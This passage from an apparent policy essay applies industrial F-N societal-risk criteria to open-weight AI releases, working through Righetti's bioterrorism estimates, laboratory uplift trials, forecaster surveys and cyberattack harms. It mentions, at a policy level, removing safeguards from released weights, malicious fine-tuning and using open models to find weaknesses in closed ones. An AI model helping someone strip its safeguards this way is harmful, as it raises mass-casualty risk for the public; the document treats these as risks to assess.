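The depot and the terminal have no margin when judged separately, but together they are at little more than half the limit, though neither has changed. This is because their worst points are at different death tolls. The depot uses none of its allowance at 100 deaths, and the terminal uses only a tenth of its allowance at 10, so the unused allowance of each offsets the other's worst point.

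If both kinds of accident were 50 per cent more frequent, the depot and the terminal would each have v = 1.5 and fail, but together they would have v = 0.825 and pass. An owner whose two sites had both failed could therefore ask the regulator to assess them as one.

Two sites that each pass can't fail when combined, because if each curve is below its own line everywhere, the sum of the curves is below the sum of the lines. A limit on expected deaths has neither problem. If each site has one expected death a year and a limit of one, the pair has two expected deaths and a limit of two.

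(If the regulator instead counts the pair as a single activity and allows it only one line, 1/n, the pair fails with v = 1.1. But it would fail a limit of one expected death a year too, so this problem is not peculiar to F-N lines.)

Other risk criteria can also be inconsistent. *On the consistency of risk acceptance criteria with normative theories for decision-making* (Abrahamsen and Aven, 2008) shows that risk acceptance criteria may violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Roughly, the axiom requires that a preference between two options not change when the same thing is added to both.

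Under the F-N test, adding the same existing risk to two options can reverse their ranking. Suppose a planner has to choose between the depot, with v = 1, and a slightly safer terminal, with v = 0.9, whose accident happens 0.009 times a year. The test favors the terminal. Now suppose the town already has another plant, where an accident that kills 100 people happens 0.005 times a year. Measured against the same line, the town's total would be 1.05 with the depot and 1.4 with the terminal, so the test would favor the depot.

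### Minimising expected disutility

Evans and Verlander's alternative starts from a disutility function, u(n), which states how bad an accident with n deaths is. The regulator multiplies the disutility of each size of accident by its frequency and adds up the results:

$$\text{expected disutility} = \sum_{n} f(n)\,u(n)$$

If u(n) = n, this is expected deaths per year, the measure that British inspectors came to prefer. A regulator who thinks large accidents are disproportionately bad can choose a function that rises faster than n. Either way, every accident counts toward the total, and the total for two sites is the sum of their separate totals.

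If a hazard has only one size of accident, the F-N line is equivalent to a limit on expected disutility, because the test F ≤ C/n^α is the same as F × n^α ≤ C, where the disutility of n deaths is u(n) = n^α. An open-weight model assessed for a single attack with a single death toll would therefore get the same verdict from both rules. When accidents vary in size, the rules can give different verdicts, because the F-N test depends on the worst point on the curve, while expected disutility is a sum over all accident sizes.

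To use the rule, people have to agree on u(n). Høj shows that the obvious candidates are hard to defend. If preventing one death is worth 7 million Swiss francs and the exponent is 2, an accident with 100 deaths counts as 70 billion francs. Only 0.7 billion of that is the ordinary value of 100 lives, so the other 69.3 billion must stand for indirect damage such as disruption. For 1,000 deaths, the indirect damage comes to nearly 7 trillion francs. Høj compares this with the world's yearly output, which he puts at under 100 trillion. For 10,000 deaths, the same formula gives 700 trillion.

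Høj recommends estimating the indirect damage of large accidents directly and including it in the analysis. This seems right, and it is at least as strong an argument against a line with a slope of 2, which is based on the same assumption but does not express it in francs.

Another gap, according to Bedford's *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction* (2013), is that the usual family of disutility functions has one parameter, which controls aversion to disasters, and ignores uncertainty about their frequency. Suppose one plant is known to have a disaster once in 10,000 years. At another, experts think the frequency is equally likely to be zero or once in 5,000 years. The average frequency is the same at both plants, so the expected disutility is too. An F-N curve drawn from average frequencies also doesn't show the difference in uncertainty. Bedford proposes a second parameter for aversion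 to this kind of uncertainty. That would suit AI misuse, where the frequencies are very uncertain, but people would have to agree on a second number.

The other requirement is that the sum is finite. If F(n) falls in proportion to 1/n^β for very large accidents, and u(n) = n^α, the sum is finite only when β is greater than α. A curve that follows a criterion line of slope α has β = α, so its expected disutility grows without limit as the curve extends to larger accidents.

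No accident can kill more people than there are, so the sum always stops somewhere. For the imaginary railway's curve, continuing to 8 billion deaths would raise the expected toll from 5.2 a year to about 23. A hazard whose curve falls more slowly, as 0.01/√n, has about 0.6 expected deaths a year if the sum stops at 1,000 deaths, but about 1,800 if it stops at 8 billion, nearly all of them from events for which nobody has any data.

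Critics of the F-N line overlook one of its advantages here, which is that a regulator could reject this hazard without knowing how likely the largest death tolls are. At 100 deaths, the hazard is already ten times over the limit set by the British line, 0.01/n. To approve a hazard, though, the regulator has to know how likely the largest death tolls are under either rule.

### Disasters that institutions cannot absorb

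A regulator who minimises expected deaths would be indifferent between preventing small accidents that kill one person every ten years and preventing a disaster that has a one in 10 million chance each year of killing a million people. Either would save an expected 0.1 deaths a year.

HSE rejects this indifference. In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, it objects that criteria which weigh costs against benefits set no upper bound on risk. HSE believes society regards some risks as unacceptable because their consequences are too extreme, however unlikely they are. Its concept of societal concern, which *Understanding and responding to societal concerns* also discusses, includes events that could have "adverse repercussions for the institutions responsible" for protecting people, such as Parliament or the government. A country can recover from many separate accidents because its hospitals,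 courts and ministries still work after each one. If a disaster disables those institutions, people will also die from other causes that the institutions would have dealt with.

This is a good argument for treating the largest disasters differently, but a weaker one for an F-N line. Evans and Verlander could accept it and use a disutility function that jumps upward at the death toll where institutions begin to fail. A sloping line also permits a disaster of any size if it is rare enough, so it rules nothing out "however unlikely". Hong Kong's vertical cut-off at 1,000 deaths comes much closer to what HSE describes. The British anchor of 50 deaths is also far below anything that would threaten a modern state, so this argument is not a reason to start the line there.

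Some opponents of F-N lines accept part of this. In 2023 the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international body of engineers, held a workshop in Trondheim at which five groups discussed how to judge risks. According to *Results of the different group discussions*, one group put "FN-criteria" on its list of things to avoid, another listed F-N curves as a source of inconsistency, and a third warned against misusing them. But the group that rejected F-N criteria also thought an upper bound on deaths might be needed as a "reference or backstop". Another group agreed that a large accident can harm society more than smaller ones that kill the same number in total, but denied that F-N curves were the right way to represent this.

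The groups' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they met straight after a session in which Høj had spoken (JCSS, *Program and documentation*, 2023).

### Problems in use

A numerical limit gives people a reason to aim for the number. With an F-N line, the cheapest way to pass is to lower the curve only where it exceeds the line. Imagine a plant judged against 1/n that has an accident with 100 deaths 0.011 times a year and an accident with 10 deaths 0.05 times a year. Its v is 1.1. Eliminating the smaller accident would save 0.5 expected deaths a year, but the plant would still fail. The plant would pass if the owner reduced the frequency of the larger accident to 0.01, although this would save only 0.1 expected deaths a year.

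It may be even easier to change the estimate. One Trondheim group warned against using risk tools to justify a preference that someone already had, and another warned against box-ticking. The temptation to adjust the estimate is greater when the operator also chooses the limit. Norway's petroleum regulations require operators to set their own acceptance criteria for major accidents, but Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) argue in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* that the authorities should set them. Even with an official limit, operators would still be tempted to adjust their estimates.

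F-N curves also leave out a great deal because they count only deaths. A model that made fraud much easier but caused no deaths would have no F-N curve. British operators of major-hazard sites must consider environmental damage as well, and SEPA, Scotland's environment agency, refers them to separate guidelines on how much of it is tolerable.

Even when comparing deaths, people care about more than the number. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities. The official consultation had noted that the risk of death was historically low, but HSE attributes the decision to the very high standard of care that society expects of such companies.

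The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson takes this further in *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), arguing that someone always takes or imposes a risk. He says it matters who does so, whether the people at risk consented, and whether they share in the benefits. Hansson is criticizing the practice of judging risks by probability-weighted averages, so his argument applies to Evans and Verlander's rule as much as to F-N lines. It is directly relevant to open weights, since most of the people a pandemic would endanger had no say in the release.

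Practitioners also misapply the criteria. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) describe errors they have seen as safety consultants. Some companies confuse individual and societal risk, for example by assuming that if one person may face a certain risk, ten people may each face a tenth of it. Others apply a limit meant for a whole site to a single accident scenario. A site with thirty scenarios, each just within the limit for the same death toll, would be at nearly thirty times the limit.

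The usual correction is to divide the site's limit by ten to get a limit for each scenario, which assumes the site has about ten comparable scenarios. Stanley and colleagues call this a generic rule of thumb that will often be wrong. If a site had thirty scenarios, each at a tenth of the site's limit, its total risk would be three times that limit. Stanley and colleagues have also seen similar plants with targets orders of magnitude apart, and calculations under which a minor event required an expensive safety system. In some assessments, several mistakes happened to cancel out.

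These are consultants' anecdotes, so they don't show how common the errors are. But HSE's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment* illustrates such errors with 26 case studies.

Even experts who apply the criteria correctly use different charts. Most dam regulators that explicitly consider risk use F-N charts, but the US Bureau of Reclamation uses f-N charts, in which the frequency is not a running total. *Tolerability of societal risk criteria* gives two examples of how the choice of chart affects the outcome.

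AI assessors could easily repeat the mistake about scenarios. Someone who compared the estimated risk from a model's help with one pathogen to a line meant for the whole release would leave out every other pathogen and every other kind of attack.

### Using the line only as a screen

Most of these objections depend on the assumption that a hazard is judged by the F-N line alone. In Britain, a hazard that passed still had to meet the ALARP test.

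HSE also used societal risk to decide which sites to examine more closely. Between 2001 and 2004, it made rough estimates for every major-hazard site and used them to identify those likely to need new policies, according to HSE's *Societal risk seminar* (2009). In guidance since withdrawn, HSE told inspectors to expect a more thorough assessment the closer a site's risk was to the upper limit. If the risk was low enough, HSE might need nothing further.

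In *Why De Minimis?*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2007) examines rules that make a decision depend on whether an outcome's probability is above or below a low cut-off, a definition broad enough to include an F-N line. Adler concludes that perfectly rational regulators would have no reason to use such rules. Real regulators have limited time, so a cut-off might be justified as a shortcut, but nobody has a good method for telling which shortcuts save enough effort to justify the accuracy they lose.

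For an F-N line with a slope of 1, a hazard whose curve just touches the line C/n has at least C expected deaths a year. It has at most about 23 times C, even if its curve follows the line up to the entire human population. Ignoring the rest of the curve can therefore hide up to a 23-fold difference in expected deaths. That would be a serious fault in a final verdict, but it matters less in a first sorting, particularly if the estimates are themselves uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

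Weighing costs under ALARP can then distinguish the dam from the railway. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million. The railway's smaller accidents kill an expected 4.2 people a year, so its owner would have to spend at least £4.2 million a year, if necessary, to eliminate them. The dam has no such accidents, and preventing its one kind of failure is worth only £1 million a year. Evans and Verlander's first objection is therefore much weaker, provided that the second stage takes place.

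The inconsistency also does less harm when the line is used as a screen. If a regulator gives each part of an activity its own share of the line, parts that each stay within their share will never total more than the whole line. Some parts will fail separately that would have passed together, but failing a screen leads to further study, not a ban. The regulator still has to decide in advance which hazards to assess together, or developers and plant owners will choose the grouping that suits them.

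When the line serves as a screen, a pass means only that deaths in large events are within the limit, so a regulator would still need other tests for fraud, environmental damage and consent. Screening also does not correct an estimate that leaves out half the scenarios. It weakens the incentive to adjust the estimate only if a pass leads to more scrutiny.

For open weights, the developer would also have to do most of the ALARP work before publication, because it can't recall the copies afterwards.

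## Estimating how often a released model would lead to mass deaths

A regulator needs frequency estimates to apply either an F-N line or a limit on expected deaths. There is no record of anyone causing an epidemic with an AI model's help, so an assessor has to derive the frequencies from separate estimates of how many people could carry out such an attack, how many would try in a given year, how many of those the authorities would stop, how many of the rest would succeed, and how many people would die.

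The most detailed public estimate concerns biology. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. A "lone attacker" here means one to five people who are not acting for a state or a terrorist organisation, and an "epidemic" kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model excludes states, larger groups and non-contagious agents, so the total risk from biological misuse would be higher.

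Righetti's estimates assume no safeguards against misuse. They therefore fit an open-weight model better than a closed one, because people who hold a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Righetti did not, however, set out to model an open-weight release.

### Righetti's six numbers

The model is a single multiplication:

$$\text{expected deaths per year} = A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D$$

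A is the number of people with enough education and money to make an attempt. L is the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory if nobody interfered. O is the share of those who would succeed in real conditions, where they have to obtain materials and avoid the police. R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that a release of the virus grows into an epidemic, and D is the average number of deaths if it does.

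Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups of people, both for the present and for a future in which AI has passed two thresholds. AI passes the first if, in a trial, it enables an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus within three months. It passes the second if it helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of security specialists scores at 7 out of 9. Arrows in the table show what changes.

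| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also succeed in real conditions (O) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a year, per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per year (A × L × O × R) | 0.0059 → 0.0117 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

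(Righetti's summary tables label the third row as the share "caught or stopped", but the derivation and the arithmetic both treat it as the share who succeed.)

The bottom row adds up to 0.0079 attacks a year at present, or about one every 126 years, and 0.056 with AI, or one every 18 years. Righetti gives each attack a 20 per cent chance of becoming an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.16 per cent at present and 1.13 per cent with AI.

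These are close to the medians that Righetti obtained by running the model many times with randomly varied inputs. The median chance was 0.15 per cent a year at present, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 1.4, and 1.05 per cent with AI, with a range of 0.15 to 12.75. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (about 1,200 to 305,000). (Multiplying the median chance by Righetti's 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives higher figures, because medians of uncertain quantities do not multiply exactly.)

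The number of people able to carry out an attack grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold. Most of the people who gain this ability are not biologists, and Righetti assumes that non-biologists are much less likely to try. PhDs account for about three quarters of attacks at present and about a fifth in the AI scenario.

Part of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that more people will try something once they think it might work. This assumption doubles R for the two less expert groups. Without that doubling, the chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario would be about 0.7 per cent.

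In another scenario, AI also helps attackers find more dangerous pathogens. The chance of an epidemic rises only a little more, to 1.3 per cent, but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year because each epidemic is deadlier. On an F-N graph, this would mostly stretch the curve to the right.

### Where the numbers come from

Righetti rates the evidence as strongest for A and D. A comes from scaling up American statistics on degrees and household wealth to the world. D comes from the history of natural epidemics.

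To estimate O, Righetti looked at how often other criminals succeed at difficult plots. One database lists 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. Individuals seeking biological weapons succeeded in 10 of 48 cases. Righetti argues that the rate should be higher for people who have shown they can do the laboratory work. He suggests 50 per cent for the less expert groups, but the tables use 26 per cent. At 50 per cent, the chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario would be about 2 per cent a year.

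L depends heavily on how long would-be attackers persist. Righetti estimates from case studies of terrorist plots and a survey that, of those who put in one month of effort, 32 per cent would go on for three months, 8 per cent for a year and 4 per cent for two years. Judging by the survey answers, graduates who would persist for at least six months account for 85 per cent of all graduates' chance of success. Because most would-be attackers give up early, AI would have to speed up the work a great deal to make a large difference.

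R is much harder to estimate. Righetti found about two people in 30 years who might have used an epidemic weapon if one had been available, which suggests a rate of about 0.01 per million graduates a year. Plots to assassinate American presidents suggest about 0.1 per million, and some survey respondents gave estimates as high as 100. Public records also omit plots that failed early. They show about one case involving the poison ricin every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that the true number was above ten a year.

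E is the product of three rough judgements: a 40 per cent chance that at least one known pathogen would spread well enough, a 50 per cent chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80 per cent chance that it then spreads widely. The result is 16 per cent, which Righetti rounds to 20. Much of the reasoning rests on private conversations and is confidential for security reasons, so outsiders can't check it.

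### Turning the estimate into a curve

The frequencies on an F-N curve should be averages over everything the assessor thinks possible. Righetti's headline figures are medians, and because their ranges are so lopsided, the averages are much higher. If the uncertainty is lognormal (symmetrical on a logarithmic scale), a median of 1.05 per cent with a range of 0.15 to 12.75 has an average of about 2.6 per cent. On the same assumption, the present-day figure rises from a median of 0.15 per cent to an average of about 0.35 per cent. Plotting the medians would therefore understate the frequency by more than half.

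The estimate also supplies only one point on the curve, at 10,000 deaths. The rest depends on how quickly epidemics become rarer as they become deadlier. Natural epidemics roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths divides the frequency by a constant factor. If, for illustration, that factor were 3.2 and no epidemic killed more than 100 million people, the curve starting from Righetti's medians would be as follows.

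| Deaths (N) | At present | With AI past both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | once in 670 years | once in 95 years |
| 100,000 or more | once in 2,100 years | once in 300 years |
| 1 million or more | once in 6,700 years | once in 950 years |
| 10 million or more | once in 21,000 years | once in 3,000 years |
| 100 million | once in 67,000 years | once in 9,500 years |

The average epidemic on this curve kills about 2 million people, close to Righetti's 2.5 million. About 85 per cent of the expected deaths come from epidemics that kill more than 10 million, although these are only about 3 per cent of epidemics. Righetti found that averages from the historical sources are also sensitive to the largest epidemics. Most of the sources imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but this drops to between 0.4 and 1.1 million if epidemics with more than 100 million deaths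 are left out.

### How far other forecasters agree

Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, reviewed Righetti's model in spring 2025 and supplied their own inputs. Their median chance of an epidemic was 0.1 per cent a year at present and 0.6 per cent in the AI scenario, and their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These figures offer limited reassurance because all eleven had first read Righetti's reasoning and estimates, which may have pulled their answers towards Righetti's. Some reviewers' 90 per cent ranges did not overlap. The groups' ranges covered about a factor of ten for the number of able people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

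The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, of people who had not seen Righetti's figures. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The institute's summary describes the superforecasters' results as similar but gives no figures for them.

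The two kinds of forecaster have disagreed more in the past. In a 2022 tournament, according to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, superforecasters gave a 0.8 per cent chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens, while biorisk experts gave 3 per cent. (These are not yearly figures.)

The survey also covered safeguards, including closed weights. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, but back at 0.4 per cent if two policies were also in place. One required the leading models to have closed weights and protections against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The other required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The result suggests that experts think the two policies together would work, but it doesn't show how much of the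 benefit comes from closed weights. A regulator deciding on a release would need that number, and getting it would have required varying closed weights alone in the survey.

Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but a comparison by the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts had forecast a risk of about 1.5 per cent if this happened. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey of 77 experts and superforecasters, whose median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. The respondents and the wording differed, and this survey also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. Still, the most likely explanation is that test scores are less informative about real attacks than the first group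 had supposed.

Respondents to the later survey also disagreed very widely. A quarter put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter at 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold gap. The survey's definition of "human-caused" included laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so plotting its median as the frequency of attacks would be wrong.

### What laboratory trials can measure

L is the easiest uncertain input to test. Researchers can give some people an AI model and others only the internet, then measure the model's uplift as the difference in how many succeed.

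*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026; Righetti is a co-author) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. Of these, 77 could use the leading closed models, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

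The trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial effect. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

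AI helped novices much more in tests on a computer than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices answered questions and completed programming tasks in biology, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. Using this result for L would give a much higher risk estimate than using the laboratory result, which is closer to what L describes.

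The Forecasting Research Institute used the laboratory trial to test its forecasters. The median respondent expected 27 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Superforecasters expected 16 per cent, while virologists, who knew the work best, were the furthest off at 40 per cent. After learning the result, respondents lowered their median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The institute also asked them to imagine a 2026 repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25 per cent of people with AI succeeded and 5 per cent of those without. Their median estimate of outbreak risk in that case was 0.7 per cent. Respondents therefore expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to only about double the risk of an outbreak.

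The trial's models are well over a year old and current ones are much more capable, so its result sets no upper limit for a model released today. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models, or one with experienced biologists. The lack of a trial with experienced biologists matters a lot, because PhDs account for most of the present risk in Righetti's model, and the assumption that AI would double their success rate is a guess.

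### Testing the model an attacker would have

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a worst-case assessment of open weights has to cover malicious fine-tuning. Few developers seem to do this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identified only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release.

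Zhang reports that, among the models available in August 2025, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

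*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) stresses that scores like these are inputs to a risk estimate. They can also be too low. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that a little fine-tuning, or letting a model reason for longer, can raise its performance well above what the developer advertised. An outsider with more time or a better method may therefore get better performance from the same weights. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian members of parliament that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

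Published weights can also lead to harm through other models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to probe because their providers monitor their use. If such an attack succeeded, the open release would have contributed to the harm, but testing the open model alone would not reveal this risk.

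Righetti's scenario also assumes that everyone in the three groups can use the AI. But if a model needs expensive hardware, fewer people can use it at first, although anyone can host a copy without safeguards and sell access to it. An assessor would have to estimate how many people such copies reach, because developers can count downloads but a single download may serve one person or a million.

### Attackers who adapt

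Attackers choose their method, avoid the strongest defences and copy each other, whereas a valve fails at much the same rate whatever engineers expect. Some critics conclude that attacks have no stable frequency and that an F-N curve for them is therefore meaningless. Righetti cites a long dispute among risk analysts over whether quantitative methods suit terrorism, and notes that two of them, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism with similar models.

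There is good evidence that the rate of attacks changes over time. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s. Ability and intent also interact. In Righetti's model, raising the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10 per cent leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their yearly rate of attempts to one per million leaves them below 33,000. Raising both brings expected deaths above 100,000 a year. If a powerful release also draws attention to this kind of attack, an assessor who treats the two inputs as independent will badly underestimate the risk.

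One reply is that acts people choose can still occur at a stable rate. Every homicide involves somebody's decision, yet the American rate has stayed between about 5 and 8 per 100,000 people a year. But people can observe that stability because there are thousands of homicides. If an event is expected once in several decades or centuries, nobody could tell from the record whether its rate had changed.

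An estimate of how often a released model would lead to mass deaths can express a judgement about the coming years without being a fixed property of the world. Assessors can include adaptation in that judgement, as Righetti does by raising R when L rises. Touzet and colleagues recommend modelling such dependencies explicitly and updating the estimates as new evidence comes in. But nobody can check forecasts of very rare events against what happens soon enough to matter.

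Anyone who approves a release without estimating how often attacks would happen is still assuming that they will be rare enough.

A regulator can also work backwards from a limit on epidemics to the rate of attacks it allows. In Righetti's AI scenario, the table's central values give about 1.1 million people who could carry out an attack, and one attack in five becomes an epidemic. For epidemics to happen no more than once in 1,000 years, those people together could carry out no more than one attack every 200 years. Righetti expects one every 18 years. To approve the release, a regulator would therefore have to believe that attacks will be about eleven times rarer than Righetti expects. That is still a judgement about human behaviour, but judging whether a rate is above or below a stated level is easier than estimating it from nothing.

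Given this objection, the result can't be treated as precise. But a range that spans a factor of a hundred may still be enough to separate releases that clearly need more study from those that don't.

Open weights make estimation harder in one respect. A company that runs its own model can see how many users ask for help with an attack, which is some evidence about R. Developers of open-weight models can't monitor use or trace misuse to its source, as Tse and colleagues note. Once they release the weights, they lose both the data that would correct their estimate and the means to act on it. A period of restricted access before the full release would give them some of that data, although serious attackers might wait until it ends.

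### Cyberattacks and the deaths axis

Cyberattacks are the other main misuse that developers test for. Most of their harm is financial, so an F-N curve, which counts only deaths, would show most cyberattacks as harmless. An attack that shuts down a hospital or a power grid can kill people, but the deaths may be spread over many places and weeks, and it is hard to tell which would have happened anyway.

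One way around this is to convert money into deaths. Righetti converts deaths into money, valuing a life at about $8.75 million, a figure from the US disaster agency FEMA, so 12,000 extra expected deaths a year come to about $100 billion. At that rate, a cyberattack that cost $10 billion would count as about 1,100 deaths even if nobody died. This seems a poor fit for a graph meant to show how many people die in a single event. Much of the case for being stricter about large accidents also rests on the fear and disruption that mass deaths cause, and an equivalent financial loss may cause much less of either.

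People who set thresholds disagree about how much economic damage is equivalent to one death. The Forecasting Research Institute's later survey treated 100,000 deaths and $1 trillion in damage as alternatives, which implies $10 million per death. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, as Righetti quotes it, lists death or grave injury to thousands of people alongside hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which implies roughly $100 million per victim.

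Drawing a second curve with money on the horizontal axis would be simpler. It would show how often an event causes a loss of a given size or more. The few cyberattacks that kill many people could also go on the F-N curve. The regulator would need a separate criterion line for the second curve, because the British, Dutch and Hong Kong lines are all based on deaths.

The frequency of cyberattacks should in some ways be easier to estimate than that of epidemics, because cyberattacks happen every day and many leave records. But criminals repeat profitable attacks, and defenders repair the weaknesses that criminals exploit, so the rate after a release could differ greatly from the rate before it. Defenders can also use the released model to find those weaknesses first. Zhang thinks attackers may have the advantage for now, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to guard against all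 of them. The expert polling that Zhang cites for this is early and covers only the short term, so an assessor couldn't yet use it to quantify the change.

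## A worked comparison of an open-weight release with existing lines

Righetti's estimates are detailed enough to take one release from an estimated frequency to a verdict. The example is purely illustrative. (Righetti placed the scenarios not on an F-N graph but on a matrix adapted from Britain's National Risk Register, which sorts risks into broad bands of likelihood and impact.)

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that passes both of Righetti's thresholds, and this release alone moves the world from Righetti's present-day case to the AI case. The yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic then rises from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent. The release fails if the resulting curve rises above a tolerability line. It could still fail if the curve stays below the line, because the curve leaves out every other kind of misuse.

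### Drawing the curve

Each point on the curve is the yearly chance of an epidemic, p, multiplied by the chance that the epidemic's death toll, D, is at least N:

$$F(N) = p \times P(D \ge N)$$

Righetti gives D a 90 per cent range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths and assumes that it is lognormal. The median is the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale, which is 1 million. The spread, σ, and the average follow from the range:

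$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 100}{2 \times 1.645} = 1.40 \qquad \text{average} = 1\text{ million} \times e^{\sigma^{2}/2} \approx 2.7\text{ million}$$

The average is higher than the median because a few very large epidemics raise it. Righetti's own figure for the average is 2.5 million. On these assumptions, 95 per cent of epidemics kill at least 100,000 people, half kill at least 1 million and 5 per cent kill at least 10 million.

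| Deaths (N) | P(D ≥ N) | F(N), present-day case | F(N), AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 95% | 0.14% a year | 1.0% a year |
| 1 million | 50% | 0.075% a year | 0.53% a year |
| 10 million | 5% | 0.0075% a year | 0.053% a year |

Multiplying p by the average toll gives about 4,000 expected deaths a year in the present-day case and 28,000 in the AI case.

The power law in the previous section, applied to the same 1.05 per cent, gives mostly smaller epidemics than the lognormal but far more of the very largest. It implies an epidemic with 100 million deaths once every 9,500 years, compared with about once every 190,000 years under the lognormal. One reason to prefer the lognormal here is Righetti's observation that forecasters, especially the subject experts, seemed to think human-caused epidemics of that size far less likely than the historical data imply. But nobody has data on deliberate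 epidemics of any size, so it is worth checking whether a verdict depends on the choice of curve.

### The lines as they stand

The British line, 0.01/N, is the natural place to start.

| Deaths (N) | Limit | Present-day case ÷ limit | AI case ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | once in 10 million years | 14,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | once in 100 million years | 75,000 | 525,000 |
| 10 million | once in 1 billion years | 75,000 | 525,000 |

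The AI case is furthest above the line at about 3.2 million deaths, where it exceeds the limit roughly 680,000-fold.

The AI case also exceeds the other lines, but by very different margins. At 1 million deaths it is about 5 trillion times the old Dutch limit of 0.001/N². Hong Kong's line drops vertically at 1,000 deaths, so it rules out any epidemic deadlier than that, however unlikely. The Australian line for existing dams is the most lenient, because its limit stays at one event per 100,000 years however many people die. The AI case is still about 1,000 times that limit at 100,000 deaths and 50 times at 10 million.

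The result is different under HSE's limits on individual risk. Spread over 8.2 billion people, 28,000 expected deaths a year is an annual risk of about 1 in 290,000 for each person. That is well below 1 in 10,000, the most HSE would tolerate for members of the public, but above the 1 in a million it considers broadly acceptable.

HSE's line is in the wrong place for this kind of event, so failing it by a factor of 500,000 is not decisive. The present-day case also fails, by a factor of 75,000, and no developer can fix that by withholding a model. HSE meant the line for "a single major industrial activity" such as a chemical works, where the number of people living nearby limits the death toll. Applying it to 1 million deaths also means extending a judgement about 50 deaths by a factor of 20,000.

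### Scaling the British line up to the world

A release affects the whole world, so a fairer comparison might be with everything that Britain tolerates from its chemical industry, scaled up to the world's population. Britain had about 1,400 major-hazard sites when O'Donnell counted them in 2009. If every one of them were exactly at its limit, their combined curve would be 14/N. The world has about 120 times as many people as Britain, which gives

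$$C = 0.01 \times 1{,}400 \times 120 \approx 1{,}700$$

With a slope of 1, it makes no difference whether the factor of 120 multiplies the frequency or the death toll, because C is the product of the two.

| Deaths (N) | Limit, 1,700/N | Present-day case ÷ limit | AI case ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7% a year | 0.08 | 0.6 |
| 1 million | 0.17% a year | 0.4 | 3.1 |
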